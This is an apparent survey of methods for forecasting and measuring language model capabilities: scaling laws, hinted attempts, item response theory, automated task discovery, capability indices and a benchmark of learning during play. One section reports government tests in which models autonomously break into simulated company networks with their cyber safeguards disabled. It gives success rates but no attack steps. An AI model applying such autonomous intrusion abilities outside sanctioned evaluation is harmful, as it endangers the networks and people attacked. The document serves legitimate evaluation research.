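Truncation and masking require a correct worked solution to every problem, and they help only if the model can follow it. Even when the prompt contained the full reworded solution, Delphi models below $10^{22}$ FLOPs scored at most 12%. For models with more than ten times the compute of the fitted models, masking gave forecasts that were much too low and truncation gave ones that were much too high. Averaging the two worked well because their errors partly cancelled, which may not happen on other tasks.

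Logit mixing needs a teacher that is good at the task and divides text into the same tokens as the tested model. For Delphi, the researchers used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the solution in its prompt. For the other model families, they used a teacher from the same family as the tested model, and the forecasts were poor.

The Delphi result also depended on repeated training runs. The average error over nine forecasts was 3.3 points with up to three seeds at each level of compute, but 10.2 points with only the original seed. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that runs that differ only in their seed can end with very different abilities.

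The main results leave out combinations of model family and benchmark where every model scored zero without hints. Van Adrichem and colleagues considered those forecasts trivial, but they aren't trivial for a developer who doesn't yet know whether the next model will succeed. Including them would show how often the method forecasts a rise that doesn't happen. The main results also leave out combinations where every model scored above zero. Of the five families, only Delphi was built to study scaling with a single recipe.

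Hints can also help rank models that all score close to zero. On AIME, seven models had success rates between 0.06% and 0.81%. Ranking them by one hinted attempt per problem was about as accurate as ranking them by five attempts without hints.

When models' success rates are near zero, there may be no single correct way to rank them. Suppose one model always solves the same question out of 100 and never solves the others, while another has a 2% chance of solving each of 50 questions and never solves the rest. Both have an average success rate of 1%. With 50 attempts per question, the first model solves one question, while the second solves about 32 at least once. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ranking of models by average success had almost no relation to their ranking by questions solved at least once in 50 attempts.

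### Predictable loss, unpredictable accuracy

Testers can read the probability a model gives each option on a multiple-choice test, so they do not need repeated sampling to find rare successes. But accuracy can still be hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that this is because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one.

The model chooses the correct option when this margin is positive:

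$$d = \ln p_{\text{correct}} - \ln p_{\text{best wrong}}$$

The margin can be much smaller than either term, so small forecasting errors can change the result. Suppose a scaling law forecasts $-5.0$ for the correct option and $-5.2$ for the best wrong one, a margin of 0.2. If the real values are $-5.2$ and $-5.0$, each forecast was off by about 4%, but the model gets the question wrong when it was forecast to get it right.

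Small improvements over guessing are also hard to detect. On 100 four-option questions, luck alone can move a score up or down by 8 points. Showing that a model's true accuracy is one point above chance takes more than 7,000 questions.

### How many tasks can researchers forecast?

A successful forecast on a few benchmarks may not carry over to others. A 2025 paper led by Nicholas Lourie found that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Lourie and colleagues cite that result in a 2026 paper and say that curves can be irregular because researchers do not tune small models thoroughly enough. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each model size, no scaling law for loss was visible. With 64 combinations, one was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

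Better tuning might therefore make some tasks look more regular. But Lourie and colleagues tested this on pretraining loss, so their experiments don't show how much the 39% would rise.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) don't assume that every task follows the same kind of curve. They trained a small neural network to forecast the rest of a language model's training run from the first 20%. Instead of the average loss, the network uses the language model's earlier accuracies and its probabilities on 256,000 individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped law. The S-shaped law did worse even though the researchers gave it the true loss at the point it was forecasting.

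Much of the improvement seems to come from using the earlier accuracies. On MMLU, a version that used only those had an error of 2.11 points, against 2.02 for the full version and 3.57 for the standard law. MMLU scores also varied little, since always predicting the average training-set score gave an error of only 3.87 points. Forecasting from earlier accuracies is useful for deciding whether to continue a training run, but it provides little evidence about whether a much larger model will suddenly succeed.

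Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, feed a model an expert's solution and record, for each token, how highly the model ranked it and how uncertain the model was. A model that cannot solve a problem may still rank the next step highly when it is given the previous ones.

They combined 80 such measures to rank 18 models on six difficult benchmarks. These rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual scores, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss on general text. They also report that their measures roughly halved the error in forecasts across an 18-fold increase in compute.

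Combining the measures seems important, because the best single measure reached only 0.54 on benchmarks that had not been used to choose it. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that loss on the reference solutions was a poor way to rank models that score near zero, and on Humanity's Last Exam it was no better than chance. A researcher therefore needs results on other benchmarks to learn which measures matter.

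Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, forecast the best scores that developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. Using thousands of models, they estimated the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of compute. On four of six benchmarks, the share of models released in the following months that scored below this estimate was within two percentage points of the expected 98%. In maths, newer models kept exceeding the estimate, so better training methods must have raised the scores that a given amount of compute can achieve.

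These estimates were tested only at levels of compute that the earlier models had already covered. The stable results therefore do not show that anyone can forecast the abilities of a model with ten or a hundred times as much compute.

### From no successes to every run

Zero Energy is a simulated company network that models have to break into without human help. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a jump in performance on it. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both newer models succeeded in every completed run. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.

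Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 11 successes in 11 attempts for GPT-6 Astra and 12 in 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. By the same reasoning as for a run of failures, 12 successes in 12 attempts rule out a true success rate below about 78%. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its true rate could have been as high as 22%. The models' abilities clearly differed, but GPT-5.6 Sol's true success rate may have been above zero.

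GPT-5.6 Sol's failures also depend on the conditions of the test. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI said that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. On earlier simulated networks, AISI found that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%.

Partial credit could have shown whether GPT-5.6 Sol was getting close to succeeding. AISI counted the steps each model finished in The Last Ones, an earlier simulation of a 32-step attack. With 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The best run finished 22 steps, so every model would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail measure.

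Those counts showed clear progress, but they were a poor guide to when a model would first complete the attack. From February 2026, the average would take about four years to reach 32 steps if it kept rising in a straight line, and about one year if it grew exponentially. Both assumptions are reasonable, but AISI reported the first complete attack, by Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, earlier than either projection. The comparison is imperfect, because a model can complete one run without averaging 32 steps, and the successful runs may have used more tokens.

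The following month, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. These results should have made success on harder networks seem more likely. But AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to "hold for a lot longer".

Step counts are harder to use on Zero Energy. AISI planted a route through The Last Ones but not through Zero Energy, which therefore has no single list of steps to count. Testers could instead give credit for milestones such as obtaining a password or taking control of a particular machine, although a model that finds an unexpected route might skip some of them.

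Tests with tasks of varying difficulty gave a less abrupt picture. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several sets of hacking tasks:

| Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

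GPT-5.6 Sol already scored well above zero on most of these. The improvement was large on all but the elite tasks, but no model went from never succeeding to always succeeding on any of them. A long attack can exaggerate an improvement, as a long chain of reasoning can, because every stage must succeed. If an attack has ten equally difficult stages, raising the success rate on each from 75% to 99% raises the share of successful runs from about 6% to 90%. This could explain much of the jump on Zero Energy, but confirming it would require success rates for the individual stages.

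Hints might help measure a model's progress before it can succeed unaided. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful run and letting the tested model continue from there. In Zero Energy, a setup error gave the models a hint in the form of more access to internal systems than AISI intended. In the next version, AISI plans to test models separately from outside the network and from a foothold inside it, which would show how much of the difficulty lies in getting in.

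Repeated sampling would cost far more. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per successful run, the 3,000 failures needed to rule out a success rate above 0.1% would cost about $500,000. Replaying part of a run is cheaper, but someone has to complete the attack first. AISI planted no route through Zero Energy, so testers would have needed a human expert to find one before they could use this method to forecast a model's first success.

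## Fixed lists of capabilities and benchmarks that search beyond them

Repeated sampling, hints and partial credit can show progress on a task only after someone has thought to test it. Most testing starts from a fixed capability list, meaning ability categories and test items that researchers choose beforehand and do not change in response to the results. Some newer methods use a model's answers to decide what to ask next, and a few use a model to generate the tasks.

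### What a fixed list does well

Testers can compare models' scores if every model gets the same questions. The GPT-3 addition results, for example, show a trend only because all eight models got the same 2,000 sums. A list of capabilities also helps testers remember to cover needs they already know about. In 2023 the AI Verify Foundation published a catalogue of tests under five headings, including general capabilities, specialised industries and extreme risks. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025) adapts the catalogue for European languages, with finer categories for style, conversation and implied meaning. The developer of a Slovenian model can use such a list to see which categories nobody has tested in Slovenian.

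The largest survey of what benchmarks cover is a by-product of research on models' internal activity. In *RepBench*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected 13,427 benchmark papers and extracted the concepts each benchmark was meant to measure. After removing duplicates, they grouped the remaining 9,576 concepts into 182 categories and 13 families, such as reasoning, coding, and planning and tool use. They could test 94 categories with plain text. For 21 of those, their first search found data from only one benchmark, so a model's score could have reflected the quirks of a single dataset.

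### What it misses

The 182 categories come from the stated aims of benchmark papers, so they leave out any ability that nobody set out to measure. For instance, a list of benchmarks in which models answer each question once will miss improvement over repeated attempts, which EBR-bench and ExplorationBench measure. Lists also go out of date. Vintar and colleagues note that the AI Verify catalogue has not changed since 2023.

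Some abilities belong to more than one category. One question in Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark from November 2026, shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The benchmark lists it under colour identification, but a model also has to read the sign and count letters. A wrong answer does not show which step failed, and a model could do all three separately and still fail to combine them.

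Li and colleagues found that language models do not group the categories as people do. They averaged each model's internal activity over the texts in a category and looked for clusters among the categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, agreement with the 13 human-defined families was between 0.05 and 0.13. Coding and mathematics often formed separate groups, while reasoning, factual accuracy and safety were mixed together.

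This is weak evidence that the human categories are wrong, because internal activity may mostly reflect vocabulary. In a related test, the researchers split each category's benchmarks in half and tried to match the halves. Matching by internal activity was correct 12% of the time and matching by simple word counts 10%, compared with 1% for random grouping.

Public questions can also leak into training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions but has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. It will score 68%, and no one can tell from the score that the extra 8 points came from memory. Keeping questions private reduces the risk, and Humanity's First Exam has published only 112 of its 544 prompts.

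### High averages and unreliable answers

An average can also hide how often a model fails on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks such as counting mugs in a picture. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout.

They ran each prompt six times. If $c$ of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all correct is

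$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

If a model answers a prompt correctly in five of six tries, its single-try accuracy is 83%, but the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is 5/15, or 33%. The strictest score multiplies the chances for the four prompts in a family, so it requires 16 correct answers out of 16.

| Model | One try | Four tries on one prompt, all correct | Four tries on each of four prompts, all correct |
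|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models got 96% to 98% right on one try but averaged 86% on the strictest score. Kelly and colleagues conclude that lack of ability rarely explains leading models' failures, since nearly every family had at least one correct answer among its 16 tries. But a family can meet that test even if the model always fails three of its four prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra failed 2.2% of single tries and failed four tries in a row on the same prompt 2.1% of the time, so its errors are concentrated on a few prompts that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time, and the rest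 came from inconsistent answers.

The variants show how narrow such a failure can be. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models gave wrong answers in 78 of 108 tries on that variant, but in only 11 of 324 tries on the other three prompts. A benchmark with one version of each question could have shown either a serious weakness or almost none, depending on which version it used.

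These scores probably understate reliability on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in a test panel had failed. A single person answering the original questions without tools was right 91% of the time. If errors were independent, that person would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time. Nobody tested people for consistency, so 86% may not be low by human standards.

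*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) revised existing benchmarks of increasing difficulty and looked for the hardest one on which a model scores 100%. This gives a clear standard, but the revised benchmarks have only 100 to 274 questions each, and a perfect score on 100 questions is still compatible with an error rate of 3%.

### Four meanings of "dynamic"

Researchers use the word "dynamic" for several ways of changing a test, which solve different problems:

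- **Renewed items:** testers regularly replace the questions but keep the same kinds of task.
- **Matched items:** a program chooses questions close to the model's level.
- **Adversarial items:** people or programs write questions that current models get wrong.
- **Open-ended search:** a program looks for new kinds of task as well as new questions.

LiveBench, which began in 2024, adds questions from recent sources every month, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. But the changing questions make scores from different months harder to compare. If a new model scores 65% in June and an older one scored 70% in May, the June questions may be harder. Testers can check by running the older model on the June questions too.

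The best-known early project with adversarial items is Dynabench, which Kiela and colleagues described in 2021. People wrote questions for a model to answer as they went, trying to find ones it got wrong. This keeps a benchmark difficult, but the scores depend on which models the writers were trying to fool.

Humanity's First Exam also selected its items this way, but with a fairly loose filter. Five models each tried an original question four times, and one failure in those 20 tries was enough to keep it. Even if every model had a 98% chance of answering correctly on each try, a question would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one failure, assuming the tries were independent. Some questions may therefore have passed the filter by chance. Most of the 18 models in the final results came out after the questions were written, so the questions were not selected directly for those models'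 failures.

### Matching questions to the model

Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong reveal little about its level. According to the forum post *A benchmark is a sensor*, a benchmark of 1,000 questions measures a narrow range of ability precisely if the questions are all about equally hard. Varying their difficulty widely lets the benchmark cover a wide range, but then few questions are close to any particular model's level, so the results are noisy.

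Educational testers deal with this by using item response theory, which puts questions and test-takers on one scale. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. How much an answer helps to pin down $\theta$ is its Fisher information:

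$$I = a^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

For a model with an ability of 1, four possible questions compare as follows:

| Question | $a$ | $b$ | Chance of a correct answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 1.5 | −1 | 95% | 0.10 |
| Well matched | 1.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.56 |
| Too hard | 1.5 | 3 | 5% | 0.10 |
| Well matched, but poor at telling models apart | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.06 |

The well-matched question with good discrimination is more informative than five of the easy or hard ones. A question can have low discrimination because its reference answer is wrong, so better models are no more likely to get credit.

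Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this to six existing benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They estimated $a$ and $b$ for every question from the published results of 102 models. To test a new model, their program gives it a question, updates the estimate of $\theta$, and picks the unused question with the most information at that estimate. It repeats this until it has given a set number of questions.

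Hofmann and colleagues tested their method on saved copies of six models from different points in pretraining. To check that the estimates were valid, they used each model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests a similar ability. With 10 questions per benchmark, the predictions were off by an average of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method using the same number of questions. The estimates also fluctuated much less over the course of training. On MMLU, their method gave better predictions and less noise than random selection did with 50 times as many questions.

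This could help researchers see gradual progress where an ordinary accuracy curve is flat. Early in training, the program chooses easier questions, which a model may start getting right long before its overall score moves. But the program can only choose from existing questions, and even the easiest may be far too hard for a weak model. In that case, adding hints might make the questions easy enough.

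*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proposed Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a way to add questions without starting a new scale. It covers four kinds of behaviour: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following detailed instructions, and keeping to a correct answer when a user pushes back. It uses the simpler Rasch model, which sets the discrimination parameter $a$ to 1 for every question.

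They first gave candidate questions to nine reference models, 40 times each, and kept those that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time. The results fix each question's difficulty. A new model starts with these questions. If it is too strong or too weak for them, a search program builds new ones by adding complications, such as a length limit or a role-playing frame, to simple requests. It rewards each question according to the new model's pass rate $\hat p$:

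$$r = 1 - 2\,|\hat p - 0.5|$$

A question scores 1 if the model passes it half the time and 0.2 if the model passes it 90% of the time. The nine reference models then answer the new questions, which places those questions on the original scale.

That last step may fail for a model far ahead of the reference models. Suppose the best reference model has an ability of 0 and the new model has an ability of 5. A question that the new model passes half the time has a difficulty of 5, and the best reference model passes it 0.7% of the time. That reference model has a 76% chance of failing all 40 tries. If it fails them all, the researchers would know that the question is hard but could not estimate how hard, so they would need stronger reference models.

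Item response theory also assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for every model. A model with an unusual ability would get some "hard" questions right and some "easy" ones wrong. The formula would average these answers into a single number, but a researcher who looked at them individually might notice the unusual pattern.

### Letting a model invent the tasks

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, handed the choice of tasks to a language model. One model, the "scientist", writes tasks for another, the "subject", and both roles can go to the same model. The search starts with a few trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting, and then repeats these steps:

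1. The scientist gets a random sample of earlier tasks, with a record of whether the subject solved them, and an instruction to propose something new that might reveal a surprising ability or failure.
2. It writes a task family as a short program containing two specific tasks, the instructions and a scoring rule. If there is one correct answer, the program checks it. Otherwise GPT-4o acts as judge.
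3. The subject tries the tasks, and the scientist uses the results to correct mistakes and adjust the difficulty.
4. A program finds the most similar earlier tasks by comparing descriptions. The scientist then decides whether the new family is "interestingly new", and discards it if not.
5. The subject attempts the tasks several times. Consistent success counts as a discovered capability, and consistent failure as a failure mode.

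With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 task families for about 10 cents each. The families fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but got a sequence of three arithmetic operations wrong. About one in five proposals still counted as new at the end, so the search had not run out of tasks.

People who checked a sample of the tasks for Lu and colleagues judged 92.2% of them clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed fairly well with human scores, with an F1 of 0.86. F1 combines the share of reported successes that are real with the share of real successes that the grader finds, and a perfect score is 1. The grader counted slightly too many attempts as successes, and agreement was lower on very difficult tasks.

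Two of the published examples suggest that the surprising results need more careful checking. In one task, GPT-4o is told to reverse the word order of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word and then replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o's answer begins with "Dog", which Lu and colleagues present as a failure to follow simple instructions. But the second step changes "dog" to "Dog", so a program that then searched for lowercase "dog" would find nothing to replace and would give the same answer as GPT-4o.

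In the other example, a supposed success at spatial reasoning, GPT-4o had to describe an object from its front, side and top views. It described a plain pyramid and gave its height as both 3 and 5 units. The side view shows a triangle on top of a rectangle, so there should be a block under the pyramid. The views also seem to conflict, since the front view adds up to 7 units high and the side view to 5.

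The name of a discovery may also suggest a broader capability than the tests show. Each family contains only two tasks, so repeated success shows that the model can solve those two, but not that it can solve others of the same kind.

### Searching a list that a model wrote

Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, used OpenAI's o4-mini to write a more systematic test of mathematics. The model divided the subject into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, such as Taylor series and hypothesis testing. It then wrote problems, solved them and checked its own solutions, which gave 8,529 tasks. The results showed differences that an overall average would hide. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini was slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at geometry and probability, but worse at linear algebra and differential equations.

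To reduce testing, a program chooses the next capability with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates unknown scores from nearby known ones. The program first turns each capability's description into a point on a map, with similar descriptions close together. After the program tests a few capabilities, the Gaussian process predicts the score at every other point, with an uncertainty for each prediction. The program then tests the capability that should most reduce the average uncertainty across the map.

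This works only if similar capabilities have similar scores. Suppose a model scores 90% on linear equations and 88% on factoring, and quadratic equations lie between them on the map. The predicted score for quadratic equations would be about 89%, with little uncertainty, so the program would skip them and miss the gap if the true score were 30%. The method therefore measures broad patterns efficiently but is poorly suited to finding an isolated ability or failure. In the experiments, o4-mini wrote the list of all 78 capabilities before the search began, so the search was still limited to a fixed list.

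Afkanpour and colleagues checked 180 of the tasks by hand. The solution was right in 172, but the automatic check wrongly rejected 14 of those. The check also rejected 7 of the 8 wrong solutions, though 8 cases are too few to show how often it would miss an error. Many tasks within the same capability were very similar.

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, ran a narrower search, for facts that a model gets wrong. Their method, stochastic error ascent (SEA), starts with 40 passages from Wikipedia. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each passage, and the tested model answers them without seeing it. If the model gets more than half of a passage's questions wrong, the program finds similar passages and tests those next. It stops searching from passages that lead to few further errors.

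Five students checked 1,000 of the questions against the passages and found every answer correct. The passage supplies the right answer, so no model has to grade the response, which is a big advantage over open-ended search. However, the search can find only gaps in knowledge that Wikipedia covers.

With the same budget, SEA found about 40 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery. The comparison favors SEA, which looks only for failures, while the other method also looks for successes and rejects tasks that resemble earlier ones. SEA instead seeks out passages that resemble earlier failures, so many of the errors it finds may come from the same weakness. Song and colleagues also report an average error rate of 38% across eight models. This rate is a poor guide to the models' accuracy on Wikipedia as a whole, because the passages were chosen as ones the models were likely to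 fail on.

### Biased graders, blind spots and lucky finds

A small grader bias can make most reported discoveries false when real successes are rare. Suppose a search proposes 1,000 very hard tasks, and the model being tested can really do 10 of them. If the grader wrongly accepts 5% of the failures, it adds about 50 false successes, so about five out of six reported abilities are not real. Afkanpour and colleagues suggest using several different models as graders. This would help if the graders make different mistakes, but models trained on similar text may make some of the same ones. Checking answers with a program or a written source is safer.

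When a model proposes the tasks, the search is also limited to tasks that model would propose. Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist, the model that proposes tasks, and it produced 2,873 tasks for the same subject model, many of them more abstract or unusual. They recommend using several scientists, which widens the search but still misses tasks that none of those models would propose.

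People also misjudge where models will fail. In Humanity's First Exam, the kinds of question that were hardest for people tended to be easiest for models. A person who judges difficulty by intuition will therefore often look for failures in the wrong kinds of question. Kelly and colleagues partly avoided this by starting with mistakes that users had encountered in actual use and posted on social media.

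If a search writes different tasks for each model, its success rates cannot show which model is better. One solution is to save the tasks and give the same set to every model, which turns the search results into a fixed list, with the usual advantages and problems. Lu and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B all 1,330 tasks written for GPT-4o. Llama did worse overall, though the gap was smaller on creative writing. The comparison may be unfair because the scientist had adjusted the difficulty to suit GPT-4o.

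Testing many things also produces lucky results. A search might try 1,000 kinds of task, with 20 questions each, on a model that has a 50% chance of getting any question right. By luck alone, the model would score 80% or more on about six kinds of task. Someone who saw only those six would think the model was especially good at them. Schaeffer and colleagues raised the same concern about the many combinations of task, metric and model family in BIG-Bench.

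Researchers should therefore treat each find as a hypothesis and test it on new questions. If they write 20 new questions for each of the six tasks, there is about a 3% chance that the model will score 80% again on any of them. Reusing the old questions would not work, because the task was singled out for its score on them. The new questions should vary the wording and details, since Humanity's First Exam shows that a model can fail one version of a question and pass three others. Researchers should decide in advance what score would count as confirmation, and preferably use a different grader.

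### When a score departs from the general trend

Researchers can also look for separate abilities in existing benchmark results. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a score that breaks this pattern may be a sign of a separate ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, provides a baseline for such comparisons. It combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

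The method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles item response theory but treats a whole benchmark as one question. For a model with capability $C_m$ and a benchmark with difficulty $D_b$ and slope $\alpha_b$, the expected score is

$$\hat s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from enough other models connect those benchmarks. This matters because Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* reports that benchmarks tend to stop separating the best models within one to three years.

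A residual is the difference between a model's actual and expected scores. On a hypothetical maths benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a general index of 155 should score 62%. If it scores 73%, the residual is 11 points, and the model has done as well as expected of one with an index of 160. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, which make this kind of gap visible.

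A single residual is weak evidence of a separate ability. On a test of 100 questions, luck typically moves a score of 62% by about 5 points. Among 500 combinations of model and benchmark, about six would show a positive residual of at least 11 points by chance. Leaked questions can also produce a residual, and so can training specifically for one benchmark. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more. The evidence for a separate ability is much stronger if the model also does unexpectedly well on other benchmarks that need the same skill, including new or private ones.

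Residuals are also uninformative when a benchmark is far too easy or too hard. With a difficulty of 110 and the same slope, models with indices of 155 and 165 should score 98.9% and 99.6%, so even a large difference in ability would barely show. Epoch AI therefore calculates a model's index for a subject only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of that subject's benchmarks. Researchers should also leave the benchmark whose residual they are measuring out of the general index. Otherwise an unusually high score raises the index and shrinks its own residual.

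The meaning of a residual depends on why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives two possible explanations. Models may have an underlying general ability, somewhat like IQ in people, or developers may work on many subjects before each release, for instance by buying training data for each. If the second is right, a high residual in maths may only reflect a developer's extra work on maths. The model would still be better at maths than its index suggests, but this would not be evidence of a new kind of ability.

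This approach can also miss the sharp jumps that began the debate about emergence. Suppose every model with an index below 140 fails a benchmark and every model above 145 passes it. The formula fits this well with a steep slope, so the residuals are small even though the change is abrupt. Researchers therefore need to check both the residuals, which are large when an ability does not follow general progress, and the slope, which is steep when an ability appears over a narrow range of general progress.

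An index can reveal only abilities that some benchmark already tests, so open-ended search could help find others. Researchers could take a kind of task that a search has found, write new questions for it, and give them to many models whose index scores are known. If the results follow the index, the task probably depends on the same general progress as other tasks. If several models deviate from the index in the same direction, and do so again on another set of questions, the search has probably found an ability that should be listed separately.

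## Benchmarks that measure learning during the test

Most benchmarks present each question in a new conversation and give the model no feedback on its mistakes, so they cannot measure how quickly it learns from them. A correct answer also does not show whether the model learned the task in pretraining or from the prompt.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, argue against testing AI systems as if they were fixed, because many now adapt after release through in-context learning and memory features. A model might fail a task when tested but manage it after a week of practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) points out that such improvement would also make dangerous abilities harder to detect before release.

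### Subtracting what a model could already do

A learning score is a model's performance with the chance to learn minus its performance without it:

$$G = \mathbb{E}[S_{\text{with}}] - \mathbb{E}[S_{\text{without}}]$$

Both terms are averages over repeated runs of the same model on the same task. Suppose two models play a game with 21 objectives:

| | Objectives without practice | Objectives after practice | Learning score |
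|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Model B | 4 | 10 | 6 |

An ordinary leaderboard would rank model A first because it completes more objectives than B, even after B has practised. But A gained nothing from practice, while B more than doubled its score. Someone who needs the job done right away should pick A, but B might be preferable if there is time for more practice and it keeps improving.

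Both conditions need the same number of scored attempts. A model that never learns but has a 10% chance of a very good game each time it plays will have at least one in 19% of pairs of games and in 65% of sets of ten. Comparing its best game out of ten with its best out of two would therefore make luck look like learning.

The score also has a ceiling. A model that completes 20 of 21 objectives without practice can gain only one, however well it learns. Dividing the gain by the number of objectives left to complete corrects for this. Model B gained 6 of a possible 17 objectives, or 35%. But the correction magnifies noise for models that start near the top, where a single objective completed by luck could count as 100% of the possible gain.

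### Ten playthroughs of an obscure card game

EBR-bench applies this idea to Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* gives three reasons for choosing the game: it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies, it needs so little spatial reasoning that weak vision should not hold them back, and it takes a long time to master. The benchmark covers only the first five in-game days of a 20- to 25-day campaign, but these still take an experienced person two to four hours.

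A model gets the rules, a map and a tool for looking up cards, and has to discover the 21 objectives itself. It plays ten times, and its score is the better of the last two playthroughs. It is told this in advance, so it can use the first eight to experiment.

The record of ten games is too long to fit in the model's context. When the text reaches a set length, normally 250,000 tokens, the system replaces it with a summary. This happens several times in each playthrough. The model can also write notes in files, which are its only way to keep specific information for later games.

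In the baseline without practice, the model plays only two games and has to score as highly as it can from the start. It can use what it learned in the first game to play the second, so the baseline includes some learning and the learning score may be slightly too low.

### No improvement in July 2026

When Epoch AI launched the benchmark on 1 July 2026, it reported results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None improved, even over 30 playthroughs, and all stayed far below the 20 objectives an experienced player completed. The newer models did better than those from a year earlier, but only because their scores started higher.

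At the time, Epoch AI averaged the final 20% of playthroughs, ran each model only one to three times, and had no two-playthrough baseline, so it could have missed a small gain. But after it introduced the baseline on 27 July and increased the number of runs to at least ten, the learning scores were still negative or indistinguishable from zero.

The launch report also found that the models' main tactical weakness was fatigue, which moves cards out of the player's deck. An in-game day ends when the deck runs out, so fatigue leaves less time for objectives.

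| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |

These figures fit a simple formula. If a 24-card deck loses one card in every round as well as those lost to fatigue, then with fatigue $f$ per round, a day lasts

$$\text{rounds} = \frac{24}{1+f}$$

The models also explored too little. Players build their own deck, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. There are 32 basic types of deck, but the models used their most common type in half to all of their practice games. More recent models did not explore more. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8.

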